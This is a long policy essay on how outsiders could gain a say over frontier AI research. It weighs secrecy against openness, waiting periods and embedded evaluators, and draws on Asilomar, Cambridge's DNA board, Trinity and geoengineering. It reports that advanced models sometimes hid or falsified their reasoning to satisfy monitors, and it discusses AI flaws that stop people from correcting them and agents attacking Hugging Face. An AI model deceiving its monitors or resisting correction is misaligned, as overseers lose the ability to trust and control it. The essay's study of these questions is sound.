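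The delay from asking for permission may also do less harm now than it would have in the past. The commenter who defended free enterprise still favoured developing AI more slowly, because a company can earn a fortune by being first while the world gains little from having the technology a few months sooner. Earlier technologies took decades or centuries to develop, so slowing them by a tenth could have deprived a whole generation of their benefits. The commenter thought that small improvements in governance would easily justify delaying AI by six months, but that only the prospect of a catastrophe or irreversible harm could justify a ten-year delay.

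A six-month delay may matter more than "little" suggests. About 31 million people die in that time, and a successful AI might have saved some of them. Even if it could have saved them all, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If a project's risk were 1 percent, the delay would have to remove two-fifths of it, which is a lot for six months, but it would have to remove only a small fraction if the risk were the 10 to 25 percent that Amodei has mentioned.

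Outsiders need some threshold of evidence before they can demand a say, because almost any technology might conceivably end the world. The physicists of 1945, for example, took the risk of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to calculate it. Nozick was right that any exact threshold will be partly arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and that doesn't excuse a driver going twice the limit. A developer's own estimate of a several percent risk should be well above the threshold.

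Altman and his critics agree that the world should not accept a serious loss of control. They could still disagree about whether a particular training run risks one, and the company that wants to go ahead usually has the best evidence about that.

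## Does keeping the work secret protect the public or endanger it?

Whether secrecy protects the public depends on what a company hides and from whom. Outsiders need details about a training run to judge whether it is too dangerous, but those details might also help a competitor, a spy or a criminal.

### What a company could publish

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate questions. The table adapts this distinction to what frontier companies now keep secret.

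| What a company could publish | What the public would gain | Who else might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model anyone can run, study and alter | People who want to remove its safeguards |
| Methods | The means to check and repeat the research | Rivals trying to catch up |
| Capabilities | Warning of what is coming | Rivals and investors, as a reason to hurry |
| Safety evidence | A chance to find the company's mistakes | People looking for gaps in its safeguards |
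| Plans | Time to object before the work begins | Rivals deciding what to build |

Bostrom worried that openness would shrink the lead of whichever AI developer was ahead. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and a safety measure would delay it by four months. It can take the measure and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its lead falls to two months, the same measure would leave it two months behind, so it may skip the measure. But openness also spreads the benefits of AI sooner and makes it harder for a small group to keep them for itself. In what he called a preliminary analysis, Bostrom concluded that openness about safety measures and goals would plausibly do good, while openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race more dangerous.

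Making public models more open may do nothing to reveal a company's private research. In *An open letter to Dario* (September 2026), Gold asked Dario Amodei to support a law requiring any model a company offers to the public to have *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download it. The law would not cover internal models, so a company could spend a year doing research with a model nobody outside had heard of. The law would also give it a new reason to do so, because offering the model to the public would mean letting anyone download it.

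### Reasons for secrecy

The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights, because a company cannot take them back once it has published them, and users can strip out the safeguards. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it has never advocated a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models. Iaso thinks this amounts to a ban. That may be right for the most capable models, since a model whose safeguards anyone can remove would be unlikely to pass a test for misuse. But open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used a downloadable model after commercial ones refused to analyse the attack on its servers.

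Competitors can learn from a model without its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called *distillation*. Willison (2026) noted that an open letter from the technology industry defended distillation as widely used, and that Anthropic had not signed it. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If Anthropic is right to fear distillation, every public release gives away part of the developer's lead.

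Announcements may also speed up a race by showing rivals that something is possible and therefore worth trying. Anthropic's unreleased equivalent of ChatGPT attracted little notice in 2022, but the release of ChatGPT set off a rush of investment. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster becomes more likely when teams know one another's capabilities.

The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 are probably the best recent example in favour of secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that unexpected AI abilities of this kind could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. If a downloadable model had been the first to find the weaknesses, attackers could have started looking for them as soon as defenders did.

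These are good reasons to guard weights and some methods. They are much weaker reasons to hide test results, safety evidence or plans.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He expected a company that built AGI to hide it for some months while using it to automate research, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government that might shut them down. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system was misaligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

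Some of those decisions would be very hard. The group might have to choose whether to retrain a system so that people could monitor its thinking, even if retraining took a lot of time and money and made the system much less capable. It might also have to decide whether the AI should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed.

Kokotajlo is most worried about flaws that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. If the system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, one such flaw could be catastrophic. He compares AI with SpaceX's Starship rocket, which blew up in tests even though the company could simulate it in detail using well-understood physics. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire, and they cannot reliably measure those goals afterwards.

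He therefore wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to the models a company uses internally. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The extra researchers would not help much if the company withheld the records they needed. But even one extra reader can help. METR, for example, noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

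The danger of concentrated power remains even if the AI does exactly what its developers want, because the same small group would then control it. Kokotajlo does not assume they would be villains. They might worry that they would be put on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid that.

Secrecy may also keep information from the public and its representatives without keeping it from rival governments. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid the work from Congress, partly because they feared losing funding, but Soviet spies found out about it. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn about a secret AGI project whether or not the American public does. AI companies' defences are imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that red teamers, who attack systems to expose their weaknesses, had got into Anthropic's internal messaging service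 through flaws in other firms' products. That does not show that foreign spies have done the same, but a government could devote far more people to the attempt.

### Would openness make rivals hurry?

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would lead to an intense race, which someone who neglected safety might win. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever the leader announces. He also used to think the best protection against bad people was for good people to build AGI first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power.

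Kokotajlo had also thought of openness as a single scale, from published weights to total secrecy. He now takes a position between the two, in which the public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people in charge, scientists could study the systems, and terrorists could not obtain the weights. Once a company's models passed an agreed score, it would have to publish its best internal results. It would also have to publish a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that its work is not endangering people, and let employees criticise it in public without approval. Kokotajlo was not confident in his change of mind, and was even less confident in these policies.

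One reader questioned the case against secrecy in a comment on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, the reader pointed out, so news from the leading company could greatly help its American rivals by showing them which research to pursue and helping them raise money for it. Someone replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already, and that credible public information would mainly help everyone else respond.

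The same reply raised the question of whether a company spends more on safety when its rivals are further behind. Much of the disagreement with Bostrom's argument depends on the answer. If rivals shorten a six-month lead, outsiders lose a lot if the leader would have used the time for safety work, but little if it would have used the time to build something more powerful.

Another commenter thought that openness would not prevent a concentration of power, because a company that told the US president everything would hand the power to the president. The commenter added that there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. The lack of one is a serious problem for anyone who wants the whole world to decide, but it is not a reason to prefer that a few executives decide in secret.

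### Models too dangerous to release

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some people at the companies had discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

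Two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the worry in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills reported, neither company ruled out an internal-only model.

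The companies disclose some of what their unreleased models can do. Anthropic has announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and OpenAI has published proofs for hundreds of other problems. So far, Kokotajlo's prediction of secrecy has been more accurate about methods and weights than about capabilities. But the companies choose which abilities to show, and they have much more commercial reason to publicize a mathematical proof than a model that deceives its monitors.

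Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks that talk of dangerous models is advertising. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he recalls that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and complains that Anthropic added some guardrails to Mythos and then sold it. This history gives reason to doubt that a company will keep its most valuable product off the market for long. It is weaker evidence that the danger was invented, since a company that really had improved its safeguards would also release the model later.

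Some people defend holding models back as a strategy. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, work on making it safer, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtake them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want their own side to dominate, because both groups think they are the good guys and should therefore go faster. He grants that Alexander's motives are much better. But if the models are secret, outsiders can't check whether a company is using its lead to improve safety.

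### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate.

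Amodei's first proposal was for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic promised to admit them regardless of what its competitors did. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

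Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Giving evaluators access also doesn't guarantee that the public will be informed, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. OpenAI has since brought in what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" (*AI #195*, 2026).

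In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

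The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that runs without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

Making researchers wait a fixed time before using each new model slows their work more when progress is faster. If software doubled in effectiveness every year, a 60-day wait would leave them with a model about 11 percent less effective than the newest one, which is a small handicap. If software doubled in effectiveness every month, their model would be only a quarter as effective as the newest.

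Somebody would have to check that companies were really waiting before deploying models internally. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. The company would then be allowed to use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The auditor could confirm which version the company had registered without ever holding the weights, so the check need not make them easier to steal. The proposal would allow the company to keep training the model during the wait, partly because a ban on training might let better methods accumulate and produce a larger jump later.

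Lotz (2026) reported two voluntary steps by Anthropic in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities. It had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence that a leading company will give up part of its lead for safety, as Bostrom's argument requires.

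### How much time would a wait buy?

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both try to estimate this. Both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their estimates are not independent.

| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
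|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The wait delays superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to each new model in turn. But the total delay is still much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A law that covered only significantly more capable models might cause a shorter delay.

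In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei could still be right that the delay hurt Anthropic, since a company can fall behind its rivals without the whole field slowing down. The model doesn't measure the benefit of better-protected weights, which was one of the main reasons for the delay.

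Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, stopping all progress for 14 days at each generation would delay that point by 84 days. He regards even this as generous to Amodei, and Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests he is right. Häggström had earlier compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop instead of slowing down a little. He argues that anybody on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whether or not competitors do the same.

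Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, along with limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that careful companies can build it safely. They disagree about how long to wait mostly because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe.

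Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's example will influence competitors, in what he calls a "race to the top". Other companies could copy its published safety techniques, and would have to match its practices to attract the best staff. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that its being there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that in this way Anthropic is encouraging its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

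### Should the public get the model first?

A company could comply with Amodei's waiting period without telling outsiders what it had built. Two days after Amodei's second essay, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast on AI, proposed an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). Under his proposal, a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Brinton had made a similar proposal eight days before Patel, hoping that if there is an intelligence explosion, people will at least be able to witness it.

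Patel expects the rule to help companies find and fix alignment problems, alert the public and governments, keep the leading company from becoming too powerful, and make the race less intense. He would not force a company to release every model it trains. The company could take as long as it needed to add safeguards, but could not use the model for AI research in the meantime. If the safeguards took two months, research with the model would wait about five months in all.

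Without such a rule, Patel thinks, companies will get into the habit of keeping their best models to themselves. Preparing a public release takes work that doesn't advance AI research, such as teaching the model to design slides. Each release may also anger people whose jobs it threatens, and the income from customers may come to seem small compared with the prize for reaching superintelligence first. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, reproduces a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investment letter's estimate that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the year.

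The obvious objection to releasing a model publicly is that people might misuse it. Someone who tries enough prompts may eventually get past the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. Patel answers that a model too dangerous for the public is far too dangerous to use for building the next generation of AI. He compares an internal-only model to a pit bull whose owner thinks it unsafe for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.

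This argument is persuasive if the company is holding the model back because it can't tell whether the model is deceiving it, as some of Mills's sources fear. It is less persuasive if the concern is misuse. Patel says that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. But a few thousand vetted employees are much less likely to want a biological weapon than hundreds of millions of strangers, only one of whom has to succeed. A well-behaved model could therefore be safe enough for research inside a company and still be too dangerous to sell.

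AdamYedidia, who was largely persuaded by Patel, doubts that 90 days without incident would be good evidence that a model could safely build its successor. Patel's own proposal strengthens that doubt, because he suggests that public models might refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals could not use them to catch up during the wait. The public could not then see the model doing the work that worries Patel most. He would also let a company use Mythos internally after releasing a version with more safeguards, such as Fable, but faults hidden by those safeguards might never be discovered.

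Under Patel's rule, the public would still know roughly how capable the companies' best models are. Distillation might help rivals catch up, which is a real drawback if the leader would have used its lead to work on safety. Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry, so no American company would give up its secrets alone, but a Chinese company could learn from the released models without observing the waiting period.

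### Seeing without deciding

Most of these measures would give outsiders more information than power.

| Measure | What outsiders could see | What they still could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A few assessors see the training and the incidents, and the public sees what they may publish | Whether the research continues |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nothing new, unless Anthropic announces each wait | How long it lasts, or whether Anthropic keeps it |
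| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Nothing new, unless companies must announce it | What happens afterwards, unless an agency extends the wait |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | What a version of the model can do | Whether the company then uses it to build a successor |
| Kokotajlo's reports and research access | Internal test scores, the safety case and the models' behaviour | Which risks are worth taking |
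| A government power to block models | Whatever the government publishes | People in other countries could not decide anything |

Kokotajlo accepts that under his proposals the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from a much wider range of people. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models. He expects many contested judgements, but thinks this is better than leaving companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

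Information can give people power if they have time to use it. Voters who learned in January that a company had built an alarming model could press for a new law, but few legislatures would pass one before a 90-day wait ended in April. An agency that already had authority to extend the wait could do so before then.

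## How have people outside the laboratory won a say in research before?

Outsiders have sometimes gained a say in research before any national law gave them one. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked a panel of residents to review them, and then let them go ahead under stricter rules. People living near the first atomic test in 1945 could not intervene because they did not know about it. These and other cases suggest that to have a say, outsiders must know about the research and control something the researchers want, such as money, a building permit or a launch site.

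### Scientists write their own rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, making *recombinant DNA*. They usually put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and copies the new gene every time it divides. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment Berg was planning with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack told students that nobody should be free to do the messiest early experiments in secret and announce them afterwards.

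Berg shelved the plan. In 1974 he and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended. In an open letter that participants received on the third morning, the activist group Science for the People said that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The participants never formally discussed the letter. That evening several lawyers warned that the government would insist on a say, and that scientists might be liable for accidents. Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for much of the dispute, writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers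 wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it.

The statement matched precautions to the estimated danger. The NIH adopted it the next day as interim rules and issued full guidelines in June 1976. These banned the most dangerous experiments, such as transferring the genes for botulinum toxin, and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment. The levels ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, the kind used for biological warfare research, where staff had to shower and change clothes on the way out. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory.

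The guidelines had force because the NIH paid for much of the research. As Berger (1978) pointed out in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, they bound only scientists with NIH grants, and the only penalty was losing the grant. A company using its own money could ignore them. The Senate considered a bill that would have covered companies and put non-scientists on a national safety commission, but scientists lobbied hard against such laws and Congress passed none. William McGill, the president of Columbia University, thought only the best scientific minds could settle questions of safety, and said the atmosphere reminded him of Galileo and the Inquisition. Berger, a lawyer for New York State, answered that scientists are better than others at identifying and measuring a risk, but have no special authority over how much risk the public should accept.

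### Eight residents and a laboratory

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest kind, in the middle of Cambridge. Some of its own biologists objected, and in June 1976 a local newspaper, the Boston Phoenix, ran a cover story on the dispute headlined "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who was already hostile to the university, called public hearings that filled City Hall. At the second, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

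The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. He explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and few would come without a settled view. He instead chose eight residents, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. None had done biological research, but several knew a good deal about disease, so the board was only partly lay.

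Sullivan asked them whether recombinant DNA research at the P3 level "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". They could hire consultants with his approval, and request laboratory plans and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. He also proposed that the universities invite the city's health commissioner to every meeting of those committees and send the minutes.

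Cambridge Day (2026), looking back after 50 years, reports that the board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. Meanwhile, the scientists tried to persuade everybody else by debating on the radio, setting up street stalls and showing council representatives round their laboratories.

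In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with precautions slightly stricter than the NIH's. The most important required any P3 experiment to use a specially weakened strain of *E. coli*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this went further than necessary. But both he and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, praised the board's work, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. In February the council voted down Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and unanimously passed the board's recommendations, with a new five-member committee to oversee the work. The rules also gave laboratory technicians seats on the universities' safety committees and required safety training, as the National Library of Medicine notes.

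The moratorium lasted about seven months. It had little effect on Harvard, whose new laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but MIT already had laboratories ready. Barbara Ackerman, a councillor, saw a limit to the city's power, saying that if scientists could not do the work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

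Few people moved from Cambridge to Belmont to avoid the city's rules on DNA research. In 1981 Cambridge extended those rules to private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind, and made them share the cost of enforcement (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). Biogen, a young genetic engineering company, opened there anyway, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the city's biosafety ordinance, the strictest in the country, helped to anchor the industry. This may be because banks and property developers would not finance expensive laboratories until they knew what the rules would be, as the historian Robin Scheffler found (MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, 2025). When Cambridge mistakenly left the ordinance out of its published bylaws, Biogen reminded the city to put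 it back.

This history shows that giving local people a say in research does not have to drive it away, but it does not prove that regulation attracted the companies. Harvard and MIT were there too, and local professors had founded some of the firms. Scheffler also notes that some companies in California looked for places without rules.

### What Asilomar left out

Scientists often recommend another Asilomar when a new technology alarms them. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) argue in *CRISPR Democracy* that Asilomar is a poor model, mainly because the scientists there first narrowed the subject to the risks they understood best, accidental leaks from laboratories, and then expected everyone else to defer to them about those risks. The agenda excluded ethics and biological weapons and hardly touched on ecology, and nobody came from the developing world. The scientists did not consider the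 deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess it reliably. When companies later began selling genetically modified crops, farmers, consumers and governments fought over such releases, with boycotts, destroyed test plots and a case at the World Trade Organization.

Jasanoff and colleagues also object to who was in charge. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy, who said that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The people who wrote the recommendations had the most to gain from permissive ones, and many biologists valued self-regulation largely because it kept legislators away. Jasanoff and colleagues want discussions to include outsiders when the agenda is set, to revisit old decisions as experience accumulates, and to allow a society to refuse a technology altogether.

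A defender of Asilomar can reply that the scientists solved the immediate safety problem. They stopped work before anybody was hurt, wrote rules within months and relaxed them once experiments showed that the danger was smaller than feared. A conference that also had to settle patents, food security and the ethics of altering life might not have reached any agreement. Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crises, although nobody in 1975 could have been sure that it wouldn't.

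The criticism also applies to Cambridge, though less strongly. Sullivan asked about public health within the city, so the board had no reason to consider farmers in other countries. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people worried almost entirely about accidents and ignored bioterrorism. But the board could have recommended a ban and the council could have imposed one, while people who wanted the moratorium to continue could only send a letter at Asilomar.

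### The Trinity test

The Manhattan Project's physicists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, where Edward Teller suggested that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy from each fusion could then heat more air and cause more fusions, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

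Such a fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. Air is transparent to most of the radiation that hot electrons give off, so a lot of energy escapes. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated early on that the chance of ignition was very low. But the physicists had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they could not rule out ignition by experiment. Enrico Fermi did not believe in the danger, but he offered his colleagues a bet on it before the test to relieve the tension, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

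Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin produced the fullest version of the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the explosion. They made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were uncertain and still found that energy losses always exceeded gains. But the margin shrank at higher temperatures, and they thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator partly to measure how likely fusion was, and found it even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. One of the physicists recalled that nobody had told them directly why the government wanted to know. The 1946 report stayed secret until the 1970s.

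Wartime secrecy meant that a small group decided, for everybody on Earth, how much reassurance was enough. The secrecy had an obvious purpose, and the physicists were right. It is hard to see how a public debate could have improved their answer.

The Trinity test did produce dangerous fallout. The army had made plans to evacuate nearby residents but moved nobody, and told the public that an ammunition store had exploded. Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, combined government test data with a model of the weather in July 1945 and calculated that radioactive material from Trinity reached 46 states within ten days. Weather records from 1945 are sparse, but the broad pattern persisted when the researchers varied the modelled weather within plausible limits, and it agrees with contamination that people noticed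 in Indiana and Iowa soon after the test.

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which paid people who had developed certain cancers after living downwind of the Nevada test site, but it left out New Mexico. According to *Trinity Test Fallout Victims in New Mexico Finally Get Compensation* (2025), the argument for leaving the state out was that the Trinity test had been so secret that nobody could collect the data needed to support such claims. The secrecy that had denied residents a warning therefore also weakened their case for compensation.

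The act expired in June 2024. A law of 4 July 2025 revived it, covered the whole of New Mexico for the first time and raised the payment to downwinders from $50,000 to $100,000. According to the Albuquerque Journal, someone who lived in the state for a year between 1944 and 1962 and later had one of 19 cancers may qualify. Claimants do not have to show that fallout caused the cancer. This is fair to people who could never prove it, but it means that the number of payments does not measure the harm. Campaigners told The Washington Times (2025) that Congress had removed health coverage from the law and that two years was too short to enrol everyone.

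They may be right about the time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 02/27/2026* (2026) lists 4,789 downwinder claims from all the areas the new law covers. Officials had approved 755 and rejected none. KRWG (2026), a New Mexico broadcaster, reported nearly 9,100 claims and nearly 1,200 approvals, worth $118.2 million, by late April. At the pace of those two months, officials would need more than two and a half years just to approve the claims already waiting, and the programme ends in December 2028, when someone who was ten at the time of the test would be 93.

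### Sunlight and balloons

*Solar geoengineering* means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles in the stratosphere. Like a gene drive that spreads without limit, it would affect people who had never agreed to it. Harvard scientists designed an experiment called SCoPEx to release up to two kilograms of chalk-like particles, too little to affect the climate, from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how they behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles.

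In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the indigenous Sámi people of northern Europe, joined three Swedish environmental groups in asking the Harvard team to cancel its balloon flight. They objected that nobody had consulted them, and that the research could lead to a technology with catastrophic consequences and weaken the will to cut emissions. The Swedish Space Corporation, which ran the launch site, called off the flight. Harvard's independent advisory committee recommended that the team hold discussions in Sweden before any flight. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

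The Saami Council objected to where the research might lead, not to the balloon itself, because it thought early choices determine much of what follows. Supporters of SCoPEx replied that only research can show whether solar geoengineering is dangerous, and that the world should find out before trying it, since it might one day be desperate enough to do so. Both sides had a point, but they never had to settle the argument because the space corporation withdrew.

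A similar dispute took place in Alameda, California, in 2024, when University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier to test equipment that might one day brighten clouds. The mayor learned of it from a newspaper. Unlike Cambridge's council, which had followed the advice it commissioned, Alameda's voted unanimously to refuse permission even though the city's consultants had found no measurable risk to health. A local veto can stop harmless research as easily as dangerous research, especially when residents feel that the scientists hid the work from them.

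In 2022 the founders of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing tiny amounts of sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking anyone. Mexico's government learned of this from the press and announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, so the company launched from the United States instead. It sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its launches, and Florida banned geoengineering that year.

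Stardust, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, is more serious. In October 2025 it announced it had raised $60 million, far more than SCoPEx had. It was developing its own reflective particle, had not yet published what the particle was made of, and planned its first outdoor tests for 2026. The company says it would spread particles only if governments asked it to. That may well be true, but the company and its investors still decide what to develop and test before then.

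Harvard's team had published its plans, appointed an advisory committee and accepted the result, while Make Sunsets asked nobody and is still in business. A scientist who compares the two might conclude that openness makes research more likely to be cancelled, and so have a reason to tell the public as little as possible.

### Asking the public about AI

AI companies have invited the public to help decide how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and used it to train a small model. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own.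 This model was about as capable as one trained on the company's principles and showed less social bias in tests. The exercise had little lasting effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

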